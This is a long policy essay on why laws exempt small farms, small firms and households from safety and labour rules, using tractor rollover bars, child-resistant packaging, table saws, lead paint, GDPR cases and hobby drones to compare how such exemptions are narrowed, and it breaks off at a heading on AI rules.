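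Among firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, size is a poor predictor of the death rate. Excluding logging, manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees had a death rate of 3.3 across all their sites. The rate was between 2.5 and 3.1 in every size group from 20 to 999, and only the largest firms were clearly safer, at 1.4. In wholesale trade, the rate was 1.5 both in firms with fewer than 20 employees and in firms with 250 to 499. In RAND's other analysis, small single-site firms were more dangerous. Neither result justifies exempting small firms as safe, so the case for a threshold has to rest on the cost of compliance and enforcement.

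A threshold based on the whole firm has one advantage over a threshold based on the site, because it keeps the rules in force at small sites of mid-sized firms, which had the worst death rates in RAND's table. OSHA's spending-law limits count the whole firm, but the exemption from planned inspections that RAND describes counted workers at the site, so it exempted many of these workplaces. RAND suggests that OSHA inspect one site of such a firm, then use the results to negotiate changes at all its sites with the firm's top management. About 114 people a year died at these small sites outside construction, and RAND estimates that more than two thirds of them would have lived if the sites had matched the death rates of the smallest or largest firms. If wrong headcounts inflated the rates, the true number of avoidable deaths is lower.

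The type of work matters far more than the number of employees. From 1992 to 2001, the death rate at sites with fewer than 20 workers was 94.5 in logging and 0.2 in restaurants and bars. Yet OSHA's low-hazard list includes logging.

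## How has the law protected people at home without inspecting them?

Most people who die on small farms are farmers and their relatives, whom the OSH Act doesn't cover. Rules for equipment manufacturers can still protect them, because a farmer who works alone buys the same tractor as one with fifty employees. Legislators have protected people from many hazards at home in the same way, by regulating the companies that make lawn mowers or package medicines.

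### Tractor rollovers

A tractor has a high center of gravity, so it can tip sideways on a slope or at the edge of a ditch. It can also rear up and fall over backwards, for instance when it pulls a load hitched too high. Either way, it can crush the driver. *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998) counted 391 sideways rollovers that hurt someone in Swedish accident records for 1959 to 1978, and 44 percent of them were fatal. Backward rollovers were rarer, at 97, but 68 percent of them were fatal.

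A rollover bar is a strong frame, sometimes built into a cab, that protects the driver when a tractor tips over but doesn't stop it from tipping. It absorbs the force of the impact and, as *Improving Tractor Safety* explains, preserves a space around the seat in which the driver can survive. A seatbelt keeps the driver inside that space. According to *An exploration of rollover protective structures (ROPS) rebate program media coverage*, the bar and belt together are 99 percent effective in preventing deaths and serious injuries. The bar also saves lives without the belt.

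OSHA issued its rule on rollover bars in 1975. The current text, eCFR's *Roll-over protective structures (ROPS) for tractors used in agricultural operations*, applies to tractors of more than 20 horsepower built since the rule took effect. The employer must provide a bar and a seatbelt on each tractor that an employee drives, and must make sure the employee wears the belt. The rule exempts tractors used where a bar would not fit, such as in low orchards and greenhouses. A tractor that only the farmer and his children drive doesn't need a bar, and on a small farm the appropriations rider stops OSHA from checking even a tractor that a hired hand drives.

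OSHA's rule on tractor rollover bars put a duty only on employers. Manufacturers offered the bars as an option from 1971 and began fitting them as standard equipment in 1985, so family farms got the protection through industry practice. CoBank's *Closing a funding gap for tractor rollover protection rebates for farmers* calls the bars mandatory on tractors made after 1985, but the rule did not require manufacturers to fit them.

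Offering the bar as an option had not been enough. According to an estimate in an older release from the CDC, the federal public health agency, more than half of the 4.61 million tractors then in use had no bar. Of those without one, 61 percent were made before 1971, so nearly two in five came from years when the buyer could have ordered one.

Rollover bars fitted as standard protected everyone who later bought a new tractor, including the farmers OSHA couldn't reach, but did nothing for tractors already on farms. *Key factors for successful implementation of the National Rollover Protection Structure Rebate* reports that 40 to 50 percent of American farm tractors still have no bar. A kit for an old tractor costs about $1,200 and takes time to install, and many farmers don't think a rollover will happen to them. *A Simple Bar, and Bill, Can Save a Farmer's Life*, from the equipment manufacturers'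 group AEM, points out that old tractors are often paid off and reliable, so their owners have little reason to replace them.

New York began paying farmers part of the cost of a tractor rollover bar kit in 2006, and other states followed. The National ROPS Rebate Program now refunds up to 70 percent of the cost and has installed more than 3,700 bars. If about two million tractors lack a bar, the program has reached roughly one in 500 of them. CoBank says that more than 2,500 farmers are on a waiting list, so the program is limited by a lack of money as well as a lack of interest. In January 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill for federal grants, according to *Equipment Manufacturers Applaud Bipartisan Introduction of the Roll-Over Prevention and Safety (ROPS)* (2026). It reports 96 deaths a year from tractor overturns, while *Energy Absorption in Actual Tractor Rollovers with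 Different Tire Configurations* cites conservative estimates of 120.

### Sweden's mandate

Sweden required roll bars on all new tractors from July 1959, whoever would drive them. At least one American company, International Harvester, provided this kind of protection in Sweden long before it did so at home. One of its engineers testified that the tractors it sent to Sweden after the rule took effect had overhead protection, according to Locks Law Firm's *Danger Fields*.

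From 1965 Sweden also required protection on old tractors if employees drove them. In 1970 it began to require a reinforced cab on new tractors, and by 1981 every tractor had to have one. The table gives the figures that Springfeldt and colleagues compiled.

| Years | Share of tractors with a bar or cab (estimate) | Rollover deaths per year | Deaths per 100,000 tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1960 | 6% | 25 | 15 |
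| 1961–1965 | 26% | 20 | 9 |
| 1966–1970 | 49% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 1971–1975 | 68% | 9 | 3.5 |
| 1976–1980 | 80% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1981–1985 | 88% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1986–1990 | 93% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Deaths fell from 25 a year to one in five years while the number of tractors doubled. The bars can explain most of this drop. The share of tractors without protection fell from 94 to 7 percent, so if the bars had prevented every death on the tractors that had them, and nothing else had changed, the death rate would have fallen from 15 to about 1.1. The remaining unprotected tractors were probably old ones that farmers kept as spares. The researchers assume that farmers drove a spare for 100 hours a year and a main tractor for 500, which would lower the expected rate to about 0.2, close to the actual rate.

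In the years in between, the rate did not closely follow the spread of bars. It fell by 40 percent in the early 1960s, when only a quarter of tractors had bars, and then hardly moved in the early 1970s as bars continued to spread. Springfeldt and colleagues mention other possible causes, including a lower center of gravity in newer models and better training. These probably helped, but are unlikely to have almost eliminated the deaths by themselves.

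Sweden placed requirements on farmers as well as manufacturers when it extended its rule to old tractors. Farmers opposed the extension and got no money toward it, but the Labour Inspectorate, the Swedish counterpart of OSHA, enforced it. Swedish tractors also wore out sooner than American ones, after 15 to 20 years of active use. In a survey of New York farmers, a third of the tractors in use were more than 20 years old, and at most 4 percent of those had bars. A rule for new tractors alone would therefore have worked more slowly in the United States than in Sweden, even if Congress had passed one in 1959.

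### Medicine bottles

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 to oversee the safety of household products. The CPSC can set standards that products must meet before companies may sell them, and it can order recalls. The Act regulates manufacturers, importers and sellers, so a person who uses a dangerous product at home doesn't violate the Act.

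One of the best-measured standards comes from the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, which the CPSC enforces. The act led to child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of medicines and household chemicals. The standard requires manufacturers to show in tests that most young children can't open a package and most older adults can.

In 1972, 216 American children under five died of accidental poisoning. The number fell to 49 in 1990 and 17 in 2018 (Bragg, 2025, *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*). Child-resistant packaging accounts for only part of the fall. *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) applied a statistical model to death rates from 1964 to 1992 to estimate how much of the fall in deaths from prescription drugs was due to the packaging. A summary of similar research by the CPSC gives a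 reduction of up to 1.27 deaths a year per million young children for prescription drugs and up to 0.88 for aspirin. The analysis allowed for changes in how much of each medicine people took and for the general decline in fatal accidents among children.

For about 17 million children under five, these figures come to at most 37 lives saved a year, less than a quarter of the fall in annual deaths between 1972 and 1990. Packaging of other products must account for some of the rest. Even so, saving up to 37 children a year is a large benefit from a better bottle cap, and the government achieved it without inspecting homes.

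The deaths have since risen again, to 97 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. In 2023, 66 of them were in the category for narcotics and hallucinogens, which may include illegal drugs, according to *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020). Packaging rules have no effect on illegally sold drugs such as fentanyl. But deaths in the other categories also rose, from 7 in 2018 to 24 in 2023, so illegal drugs may not fully explain the increase. Qin warns that these records don't show how many of the deaths child-resistant packaging would have prevented.

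The Act also lets households give up the protection. A patient can ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap, and anyone can move pills into a weekly organizer that a toddler can open. This helps people with arthritis, but a visiting grandchild may be poisoned as a result.

### Table saws

The CPSC tried for years to require safer table saws, as it had required safer medicine bottles. A table saw has a blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. About 30,000 people a year went to American emergency rooms after touching the blade, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). In 2017, when the agency studied these injuries in detail, about one in ten was an amputation.

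In 2003 the inventors of a safer saw, associated with the company SawStop, petitioned the CPSC to require a system like theirs. Their system puts a small electrical signal on the blade, detects the change when skin touches it, and stops the blade so fast that the user usually gets only a shallow cut. The CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The saw would have to limit the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a test probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one meter per second. Manufacturers could use any technology that passed the test.

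Under the Act, the CPSC must show more than a gain in safety before it can impose a requirement. If an industry standard already addresses the risk, the agency must find that the standard is unlikely to reduce injuries enough, or that too few companies will follow it. It must also find that the benefits of its own requirement bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and choose the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk.

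Since 2010, an industry standard had required a better blade guard that users could take off and put back more easily. But emergency rooms treated about 30,100 saw injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. Although the number of saws in use grew somewhat over that period, injuries per saw showed no statistically significant trend either. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, examined 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with the new guard. More than half of the users in those cases had taken it off. The CPSC reports that people remove guards to see the blade or make certain cuts, and nobody checks home garages, so a guard that gets in the way of the work is a weak safeguard there.

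The CPSC estimated that its rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency rooms, with a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' group, predicted in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that saws would more than double in price and that some small manufacturers would close. The cheapest saws cost $129, so the extra parts would be a large share of the price. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, also objected, calling the CPSC's analysis of the cost to small firms deficient.

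Patents made the dispute worse. Bosch had developed a competing system that passed the CPSC's test, but SawStop complained to a federal trade agency, which in 2017 barred Bosch from importing or selling its saw in the United States. Rivals could reasonably fear that a safety rule would force them to buy from the company that had asked for it. Two of SawStop's patents had expired by 2023, which weakened this objection. The patents affected the price of safer saws and who would profit from them, but not whether the technology prevents finger injuries.

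In August 2025 the agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced that it would drop the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* listed it among proposals that had stayed on the agenda for years without final action. The National Consumers League had opposed the Federal Trade Commission's recommendation to roll back the proposal, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The withdrawal took effect on September 29, 2025, and the Federal Register notice (2025) says any future attempt would need a new proposal. That looks unlikely soon, because the agency was still removing old provisions from its rulebook in September 2026 as part of what CPSC (2026) describes as President Trump's deregulation policy.

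Buyers can still choose a saw with the system, just as farmers could choose a tractor with a roll bar in the 1970s. But 22 years after the petition, no federal rule required the system on saws.

### Lead paint and the homeowner

The CPSC banned lead paint for household use in 1978, which ended the hazard in new houses but left the old paint on the walls of millions of others. Sanding or scraping that paint makes a fine dust, and a small child who swallows enough of it can suffer permanent brain damage. Manufacturers can't redesign paint that is already on a wall, so the government has to regulate the people who disturb it.

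The Environmental Protection Agency's renovation rule, which took effect in 2010, protects people at home from lead paint by regulating contractors. Anyone paid to disturb more than a small area of paint in a house built before 1978 generally needs certification, and must seal off the work area, avoid the dustiest methods and clean up afterwards. The rule also covers landlords who do their own repairs, because the rent counts as payment, and people who renovate houses to sell them at a profit. It doesn't apply to homeowners who work on the homes they live in.

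A father can therefore sand the windows of a house from 1920 while his two-year-old plays in the next room without breaking the rule, though a contractor who did the same could be fined. The father decides how to sand the windows, but the child is in more danger from the dust. Neighbors and the next family to buy the house may also be exposed. Federal law makes sellers disclose any lead paint they know about, but many have never tested for it.

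The agency has considered these other people when regulating hired work. At first, an owner could let a contractor skip the precautions if no child under six and no pregnant woman lived in the house. The agency removed this option in 2010, partly because children visit houses they don't live in and families with children buy them. The same reasoning applies when owners do the sanding themselves, but the agency left their exemption in place.

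### When private conduct reaches the public

European data protection law has a household exemption too, and judges have limited it by asking whom the activity affects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts duties on anyone who decides how and why to process personal data. Processing includes storing or publishing the data by computer. The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, a person would need a legal basis to keep friends' birthdays on a phone. The 1995 law that the GDPR replaced had the same exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in two cases about ordinary people at home.

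In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish church parish, made web pages on her home computer about 18 of her colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies, mostly in a friendly way, gave some of their telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. She hadn't asked their permission, and although she took the pages down when she learned that some of them objected, Swedish prosecutors charged her. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that the household exclusion in EU data protection law covers only private or family life, which did not include publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people.

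After several attacks on his house in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš put a camera under the roof that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. It recorded two suspects in an attack on his window, and he gave the video to the police. One suspect then questioned whether the filming was legal, and the Czech data protection authority found that Ryneš had broken the law. The Court held in 2014 that his filming was not a purely household activity, because the camera pointed outwards and covered a public space.

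Ryneš could still keep his camera after losing the exclusion if he could justify the filming under the same general law as a company. The Court noted that this law also allows people to protect their property, health and family, and that national authorities should take these interests into account. Still, that is a lot to ask of a parish volunteer or a frightened homeowner, and lighter duties might have suited both better than applying all of the rules or none. The Court's reason for drawing the line there is still sound, because a stranger on the footpath loses the same privacy whether the camera belongs to a homeowner or a shop.

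Both cases also weaken the privacy argument for exempting households. Nobody had to enter Lindqvist's home to read her web page, or Ryneš's to see where his camera pointed. The father sanding his windows is different, because an official would have to come inside to see what he was doing.

The GDPR also regulates some of the companies that supply households. Its preamble says the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so a social network has duties even when the person posting family photos has none. But a company that builds a camera and never handles the recordings isn't processing anyone's data, so the GDPR only encourages it to design for privacy.

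### When product rules work

Product rules are easiest to enforce when there are few manufacturers. Millions of households own walk-behind lawn mowers, but the CPSC estimates that about 34 suppliers must keep test records under its mower safety standard, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Renews Paperwork for Safe Walk-Behind Lawn Mowers*. An agency can check 34 companies with a small staff. However, a few companies can also organize against a rule more easily than millions of users can organize for it, as the table-saw dispute suggests. Governments that want to put duties on a small number of AI developers face the same trade-off.

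The manufacturer must also be able to design the product to remove the hazard, or at least prevent the injury. A rollover bar works even if the driver makes a mistake, and a SawStop blade stops even if the user is careless. Mowers are a partial success at best. All new walk-behind models have had to meet the standard since 1982, yet about 35,000 people a year went to emergency rooms with injuries from them between 2013 and 2015, according to CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers*. Without a comparison from before the standard, that figure doesn't show how many injuries the standard prevented.

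Users must then leave the safeguard in place. They are more likely to do so if it doesn't interfere with the job, which is why people remove blade guards and why built-in brakes may work better. Some tractor rollover bars fold down so that the tractor can pass under low branches, and drivers may leave them folded. In Italy, most deaths in tractor rollovers occur when the bar is missing or folded down, according to *Machinery Safety and Ergonomics*. A manufacturer could make a bar that doesn't fold, but then a fruit grower might remove it.

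Finally, the old products have to go out of use, which can take much longer than passing the rule. A family uses up a bottle of aspirin in months or a few years, so child-resistant caps could reach most homes quickly. The larger workshop saws last more than 20 years on average, and about ten million table saws of all kinds were in use in 2021. Many American tractors without roll bars are over 40 years old. Governments can wait for owners to replace these products or pay them to upgrade, as the rebate program does. They can also require upgrades, as Sweden did, but only this option needs someone to check on the user.

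## What makes an exemption last, and what ends it?

Product rules protect people on exempt farms and in private homes without ending the exemptions. Reformers have also tried to narrow the exemptions, with mixed results. Congress has renewed the small farm rider for fifty years, but it repealed a similar exemption for hobby drones after six years.

### Three exemptions that Congress narrowed

Congress extended the minimum wage to farms 28 years after excluding them. From 1967 it applied only to farms that had used more than 500 days of hired labor in any quarter of the previous year, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time workers. These farms had gained most from the exclusion. The minimum for their workers started at $1.00 an hour, compared with $1.40 in industries already covered, and no farm had to pay overtime.

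The politics had changed since 1938. Southern members of Congress had just lost their fights against the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, and the main union federation now supported farm workers. Grape pickers in Delano, California, went on strike in September 1965 and marched to the state capital the following spring, while Congress worked on the bill.

In 1972 Congress lowered the number of employees at which a firm became subject to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, from 25 to 15. Civil rights groups and unions had campaigned for wider coverage, and a House committee had proposed a threshold of eight. The same law let the federal agency in charge of Title VII sue private employers, so workers in firms with 15 to 24 employees gained protection from job discrimination at the same time as the agency gained the power to enforce it in court.

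Congress extended the minimum wage to domestic workers in 1974. Housekeepers had formed a national organization, the Household Technicians of America, three years earlier, and Representative Shirley Chisholm of New York, whose mother had cleaned houses, argued for them in Congress. President Richard Nixon vetoed a similar bill in 1973 but signed the 1974 bill. Like the 1966 law, it also raised the minimum wage for millions of other workers, so a member of Congress who objected to covering housekeepers had to vote against a general pay raise.

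### Failed attempts on farms

In 1997 a 16-year-old from Rhode Island died in an accident on a small farm. Jack Reed, a senator from that state, introduced a bill in October 1998 to let OSHA investigate such deaths, but it never left committee, according to ProPublica's record. In March 1999 he tried again with an amendment to an emergency spending bill. Wolfe, in *Small farms immune to safety investigations*, describes the amendment as covering only children, but Reed described it in the Congressional Record (1999) as covering the death of any employee. The amendment would have let OSHA investigate the cause of a death but not impose a fine or order changes.

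Reed withdrew the amendment before a vote. He said he did so to avoid delaying the emergency bill, and Wolfe writes that the amendment had no chance of passing. Reed also explained that his colleagues on the labor committee, some of whom had offered to help, could do little because the restriction was in a spending bill and only another spending bill could change it. The members who control the rider therefore know less about worker safety than the labor committee does, and they are usually in a hurry to pass a budget.

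In 2019, Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut chaired the House subcommittee that writes OSHA's budget, which gave her more power over the rider. She tried to remove it, but negotiators put it back in the final bill that December. A few months earlier, an auger had killed 18-year-old Landon Gran while he cleaned a grain bin alone on a small Minnesota farm. His mother, Michele Gran, told his story to state legislators. Wolfe reports that the legislators supported funding for safety grants and education, which the state's Farm Bureau could accept more easily than inspections.

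The Labor Department tried to protect hired children more directly in September 2011, when it proposed updating its 1970 list of farm jobs too dangerous for them. The proposal would have barred hired children under 16 from driving almost any powered machine and from working in manure pits, and kept everyone under 18 out of commercial grain silos and feedlots. By law, none of this applied to children working for their parents. But the department also proposed a narrow reading of that exception, which worried families who owned a farm jointly with relatives or through a company.

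In February 2012 the department offered to rewrite the part about parents. In April it withdrew the whole proposal, citing complaints about the effect on small family farms, and promised not to revive it while Barack Obama was president. The protests about family farms also ended the proposed limits on jobs for hired children, most of which the department could have kept without changing the parental exception.

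OSHA tried to inspect grain storage after 2010, the deadliest year on record for people trapped in grain. Hall gives 26 deaths for that year, and OSHA's deputy chief, Jordan Barab, gave 31. In a memo of June 28, 2011, the agency told its staff that the rider protects a "farming operation", which means growing and harvesting crops or raising livestock. Drying, cleaning and storing grain for sale came after the harvest and had a different industry code. OSHA could therefore inspect a grain bin on a farm with two employees, but not the field next to it.

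The memo got little attention until OSHA used this reasoning in Nebraska, where it inspected C.O. Grain, issued 16 citations and proposed $132,000 in fines. Senator Mike Johanns said the business was a family corn and soybean farm with one employee from outside the family. Barab replied in EHS Today's *OSHA Deputy Chief* that C.O. Grain had listed itself as a grain wholesaler and had not called itself a farm when inspectors first came.

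Forty-three members of Congress wrote to the labor secretary demanding that OSHA change its position, according to ISHN's *Congress reminds OSHA of small farm exemption* (2014). In a statement attached to the January 2014 spending bill, Congress said that the exemption covers grain storage on farms and told OSHA to consult the Department of Agriculture before redefining such work. The Labor Department withdrew the memo by letter on February 10, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Bows to Pressure*. The exemption for a small farm's own grain still stands.

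The legislators had a reasonable legal point, since most people would call storing one's own corn part of farming. But a grain bin is just as dangerous whatever the work is called. Barab said OSHA's wider grain campaign, which included letters to every grain business in the country, had saved lives, and he cited the fall in deaths to eight in 2012. Deaths would probably have fallen some of the way anyway after a record year, and most of the campaign concerned businesses that OSHA could already inspect.

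### The drone exemption

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air traffic, left model aircraft alone for decades. From 1981 it published safety suggestions that hobbyists were free to ignore. In 2007 it announced mandatory rules for commercial drones but kept the voluntary approach for recreational ones. Congress made that approach law in 2012. Section 336 of that year's aviation act barred the FAA from making any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions, which the D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018) lists:

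- The owner flew it strictly for recreation.
- The owner followed the safety guidelines of a national hobby organization.
- It weighed no more than 55 pounds.
- It gave way to manned aircraft.
- Before flying within five miles of an airport, the owner notified the airport and its control tower.

The FAA could still penalize hobbyists who endangered other aircraft, but it couldn't write rules to prevent dangerous flights. The small farm rider is nearly the reverse, because OSHA has rules for small farms but can't enforce them.

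As drones became popular, the FAA tried to find out who owned them. In December 2015 it required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register online, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with an identification number. Those who didn't register risked fines and up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists signed up, according to *That Won't Fly*, an account of the case that followed by the law firm Kelley Drye.

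John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, D.C., sued the FAA without a lawyer and won. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (D.C. Circuit, May 2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh held that the agency's registration requirement was plainly a rule about model aircraft, which the exemption barred. The FAA argued that federal law had always required aircraft to be registered and that it had merely stopped overlooking hobbyists. Kavanaugh answered that the agency had created new duties and penalties for people who had never had to deal with it before. The court accepted that registration might improve safety but left Congress to decide whether to change the exemption.

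Four months later, a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter about 300 feet above the water near Staten Island, New York. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Inflight collision of UAS and helicopter*, records minor damage to the helicopter and no injuries. Reuters' *U.S. Probing Collision Between Civilian Drone, Army Helicopter* (2017) reported that investigators recovered a motor and an arm of the drone from the helicopter and identified the operator within two weeks.

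The crash was weaker evidence against the exemption than it seemed. The operator had deliberately flown the drone out of his sight, and section 336 covered only aircraft that the operator could see, so the FAA could already regulate his flight. Investigators also found him without much trouble. The NTSB listed his incomplete knowledge of the regulations as a contributing cause, which supports testing hobbyists more than it supports registering them.

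Congress restored registration that December, in its annual defense act, but kept the rest of the exemption. The campaign against section 336 then grew. In February 2018 a video showed a drone just above an airliner that was coming in to land. Unions for airline pilots and air traffic controllers wrote to Congress with the airlines' trade group (ALPA, NATCA and A4A, 2018). They pointed out that the FAA might never find the person responsible, and that it couldn't require hobby drones to carry equipment that would identify them in flight.

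Companies that fly drones for business also wanted repeal, because they hoped to deliver packages and spray crops in airspace they would share with hobbyists. In *Hobbyist and Model Aircraft Should be Regulated by the FAA* (2018), their trade group, the Commercial Drone Alliance, complained that many owners wrongly believed they were exempt although they had no connection to a hobby organization. Most registered hobbyists were indeed outside the largest such organization, the Academy of Model Aeronautics. Its 200,000 members would have made up only about a quarter of registered hobbyists even if every member had registered with the FAA.

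The Academy of Model Aeronautics defended the exemption in its *AMA Response to Commercial Drone Alliance*. It said it had managed its members safely for more than eighty years, which saved the FAA work, and that repeal would discourage inventors. But it accepted that Congress might need to clarify who was exempt, and that more sophisticated drones should carry electronic identification.

Neither side had good figures on the danger. Pilots and others had reported more than 6,000 drone sightings since 2014, many of them near airports or manned aircraft. But FAA officials told Congress's auditors that they couldn't verify that most of these involved drones, according to GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018). Small drones are hard to recognize from a cockpit and usually don't show up on radar. Anyone who flew one into the path of an airliner had failed to meet at least one of the five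 conditions, but the reports didn't show how many of the operators were hobbyists, or how many of those hobbyists met all five.

In July 2018 Taylor lost a second case, when the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FAA could apply its ordinary drone rules to any recreational flight that failed one of the exemption's conditions. The agency therefore already had authority over careless hobbyists, but it had no way to tell them apart from the exempt ones, or to give the exempt ones any instructions before something went wrong.

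Congress repealed section 336 on October 5, 2018, in a large bill that renewed the FAA's programs. Its replacement, *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* (United States Code, 2020), still lets hobbyists fly without the certificate that commercial pilots need. In return, they must register, pass a safety test, stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace and get permission before flying in controlled airspace near airports. The law also lets the FAA require electronic identification for drones, which it now does. This tiering places little burden on hobbyists, who can take the test online.

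It isn't clear how much safer the new rules made flying. A later GAO report recommended that the FAA identify and collect the data it needed to evaluate its enforcement against drone users.

### Home care: a change that may not last

The 1974 law that covered housekeepers exempted people who provide "companionship services" to someone elderly or disabled. The Labor Department applied this exemption to aides who worked for commercial agencies as well as those families hired directly, and the Supreme Court upheld that policy in 2007. In 2013 the department issued a new rule that defined companionship more narrowly and barred agencies from using the exemption at all. Enforcement began in 2015 after a court fight, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

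On July 2, 2025, the department proposed returning to the old policy. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a government ally of small care agencies, welcomed the proposal in *Advocacy Supports DOL's Rescission of Companion Care Rule* (2025) and recalled its 2012 warning that the department was underestimating the cost to small businesses. The ACLU (2025) objected that the change would set millions of paid caregivers back 50 years.

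On July 25, before this debate had ended, the department sent its investigators a memo telling them to drop any case against an agency that claimed the exemption and not to open new ones, the law firm Littler (2025) reported. The 2013 rule stayed in force, so an aide could still sue for unpaid overtime, but the government would not help her. The memo alone gave home care agencies an enforcement limit much like the one that protects small farms.

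Meanwhile, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the rule that the department was trying to abolish. In April 2026 it let stand a $15 million judgment against a home-care agency in *U.S. Dep't of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services*, a case about overtime from 2018 to 2021. The court reasoned that Congress had given the department authority to decide whether such agencies could use the exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL's $15 Million Victory in Home-Care Wage Case Survives Appeal* (2026). The same authority would probably let the department bring the exemption back.

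In July 2026, PHI (2026), a research and advocacy group for care workers, still described the rollback as a proposal. The department has since finished a separate rule that makes it easier to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. Agencies that can classify their aides as contractors have less need of an exemption. The rule takes effect on January 22, 2027, according to PHI's *A New Federal Rule Will Further Undercut Home Care Workers' Labor Rights* (2026).

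### Comparing the explanations

Four things might explain why some of these attempts succeeded: harm to outsiders, a visible disaster, organized support for change, and an inexpensive way to identify the users. The table shows how far each was present.

| Attempt | Who was at risk | Prominent accident | Organized support for change | Cheap to identify users? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large farms, 1966 | Workers | No | Unions, civil rights groups | Yes | Narrowed |
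| Firms with 15–24 employees, 1972 | Workers and applicants | No | Civil rights groups, unions | Yes | Narrowed |
| Household employers, 1974 | Workers | No | Household workers, unions | No | Narrowed |
| Deaths on small farms, 1999 | Workers | Yes, one death | Little | Mostly | Failed |
| Farm jobs for children, 2011 | Hired children | Repeated deaths | Child labor and farm worker advocates | Mostly | Withdrawn |
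| Grain storage, 2011 | Workers | Yes, a record year | Little | Mostly | Withdrawn |
| Home care agencies, 2013 | Workers | No | Unions, worker advocates | Yes | Narrowed, then unenforced |
| Hobby drones, 2018 | People in other aircraft | Yes, no injuries | Airlines, pilots, controllers, drone companies | Yes, on the ground | Lighter duties |

Any pattern in these eight cases is only suggestive. There are too few of them to settle the question, and all of them left a good record, which quiet failures usually don't, so they are not a random sample.

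Visible disasters have the weakest record of ending exemptions. Deaths came before all three failed attempts to regulate farms, while Congress narrowed three exemptions without an accident to prompt it. The drone collision hurt nobody, but Congress seems to have worried that a drone could bring down an airliner with hundreds of people on board. Farm workers die one or two at a time, so even a record year for grain deaths doesn't include a single event of that size.

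Harm to outsiders fits the drone case well but none of the other successes. It also helps explain why European judges refused to treat Lindqvist's web page and Ryneš's camera as purely household matters. But the lead paint rule still exempts homeowners, even though dust from their work can reach other people. Harm to outsiders may count politically only when an organized group speaks for them, as pilots and airlines do for airline passengers.

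Organized support fits the cases best. All five successful changes had it, including the home care rule, and two of the three failures had very little. The third failure, the proposal on child labor, had committed advocates, but they were much weaker than the farm lobby. This reasoning could be circular, because it is easy to call a group strong only after it has won. Membership numbers are a partial check, but they don't predict the result in the drone case. The Academy of Model Aeronautics lost even though it had more than twice as many members as the pilots' and controllers' unions combined. Its opponents also included whole industries with business reasons to want hobbyists regulated. No industry loses money when a small farm is unsafe, so Reed had only bereaved families and a recommendation from the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body.

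Being able to identify users easily seems to affect how well a new duty works more than whether it passes. Most farms are already known to the tax and agriculture departments, and that hasn't helped their workers. In 1974 Congress extended the wage law to households with a housekeeper, though nobody had a list of them. Such households' poor record of paying Social Security tax suggests that many ignored the wage law too. William Field, a farm safety specialist at Purdue University, raises a different problem in Wolfe's article, asking how large an army of inspectors it would take to regulate the roughly 60,000 farms in Indiana alone. Registering drones also solved only part of the problem, since a name in a database doesn't reveal who is flying near a runway.

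Whether Congress or an agency made the change is not in the table, but it may matter as much as any of the four differences that are. The changes that Congress wrote into permanent law in 1966, 1972, 1974 and 2018 are all still in force. Changes that agencies made alone have been much less durable. The Labor Department withdrew the grain memo and the child labor proposal, a court struck down drone registration before Congress restored it, and the home care rule has gone unenforced since 2025. Congress usually acts only when support is broad, so that support may explain the durability better than the form of the law does. Statutes can be reversed too, as when Colorado replaced its AI law.

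State courts can also end an exemption without a legislative majority. In 2020 Washington's supreme court ruled that the overtime exemption for dairy workers violated the state constitution, and the legislature then extended overtime to other farm workers. In July 2026 a Washington court ended a wage-law exemption for live-in caregivers in adult homes, some of whom had earned $110 to $145 a day for round-the-clock shifts, according to Human Resources Director's *Washington court voids live-in wage exemption for adult home caregivers* (2026).

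Each of the four acts of Congress left part of an exemption in place. Farms below the labor limit, firms with 14 employees, and paid companions all stayed outside the laws that Congress extended, and hobbyists got lighter duties than commercial pilots. Limiting the changes made them easier to pass but didn't guarantee success. Reed asked only for an investigation after a death, with no penalty, and couldn't get a vote on it.

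## Which AI rules already exempt individuals and small firms?

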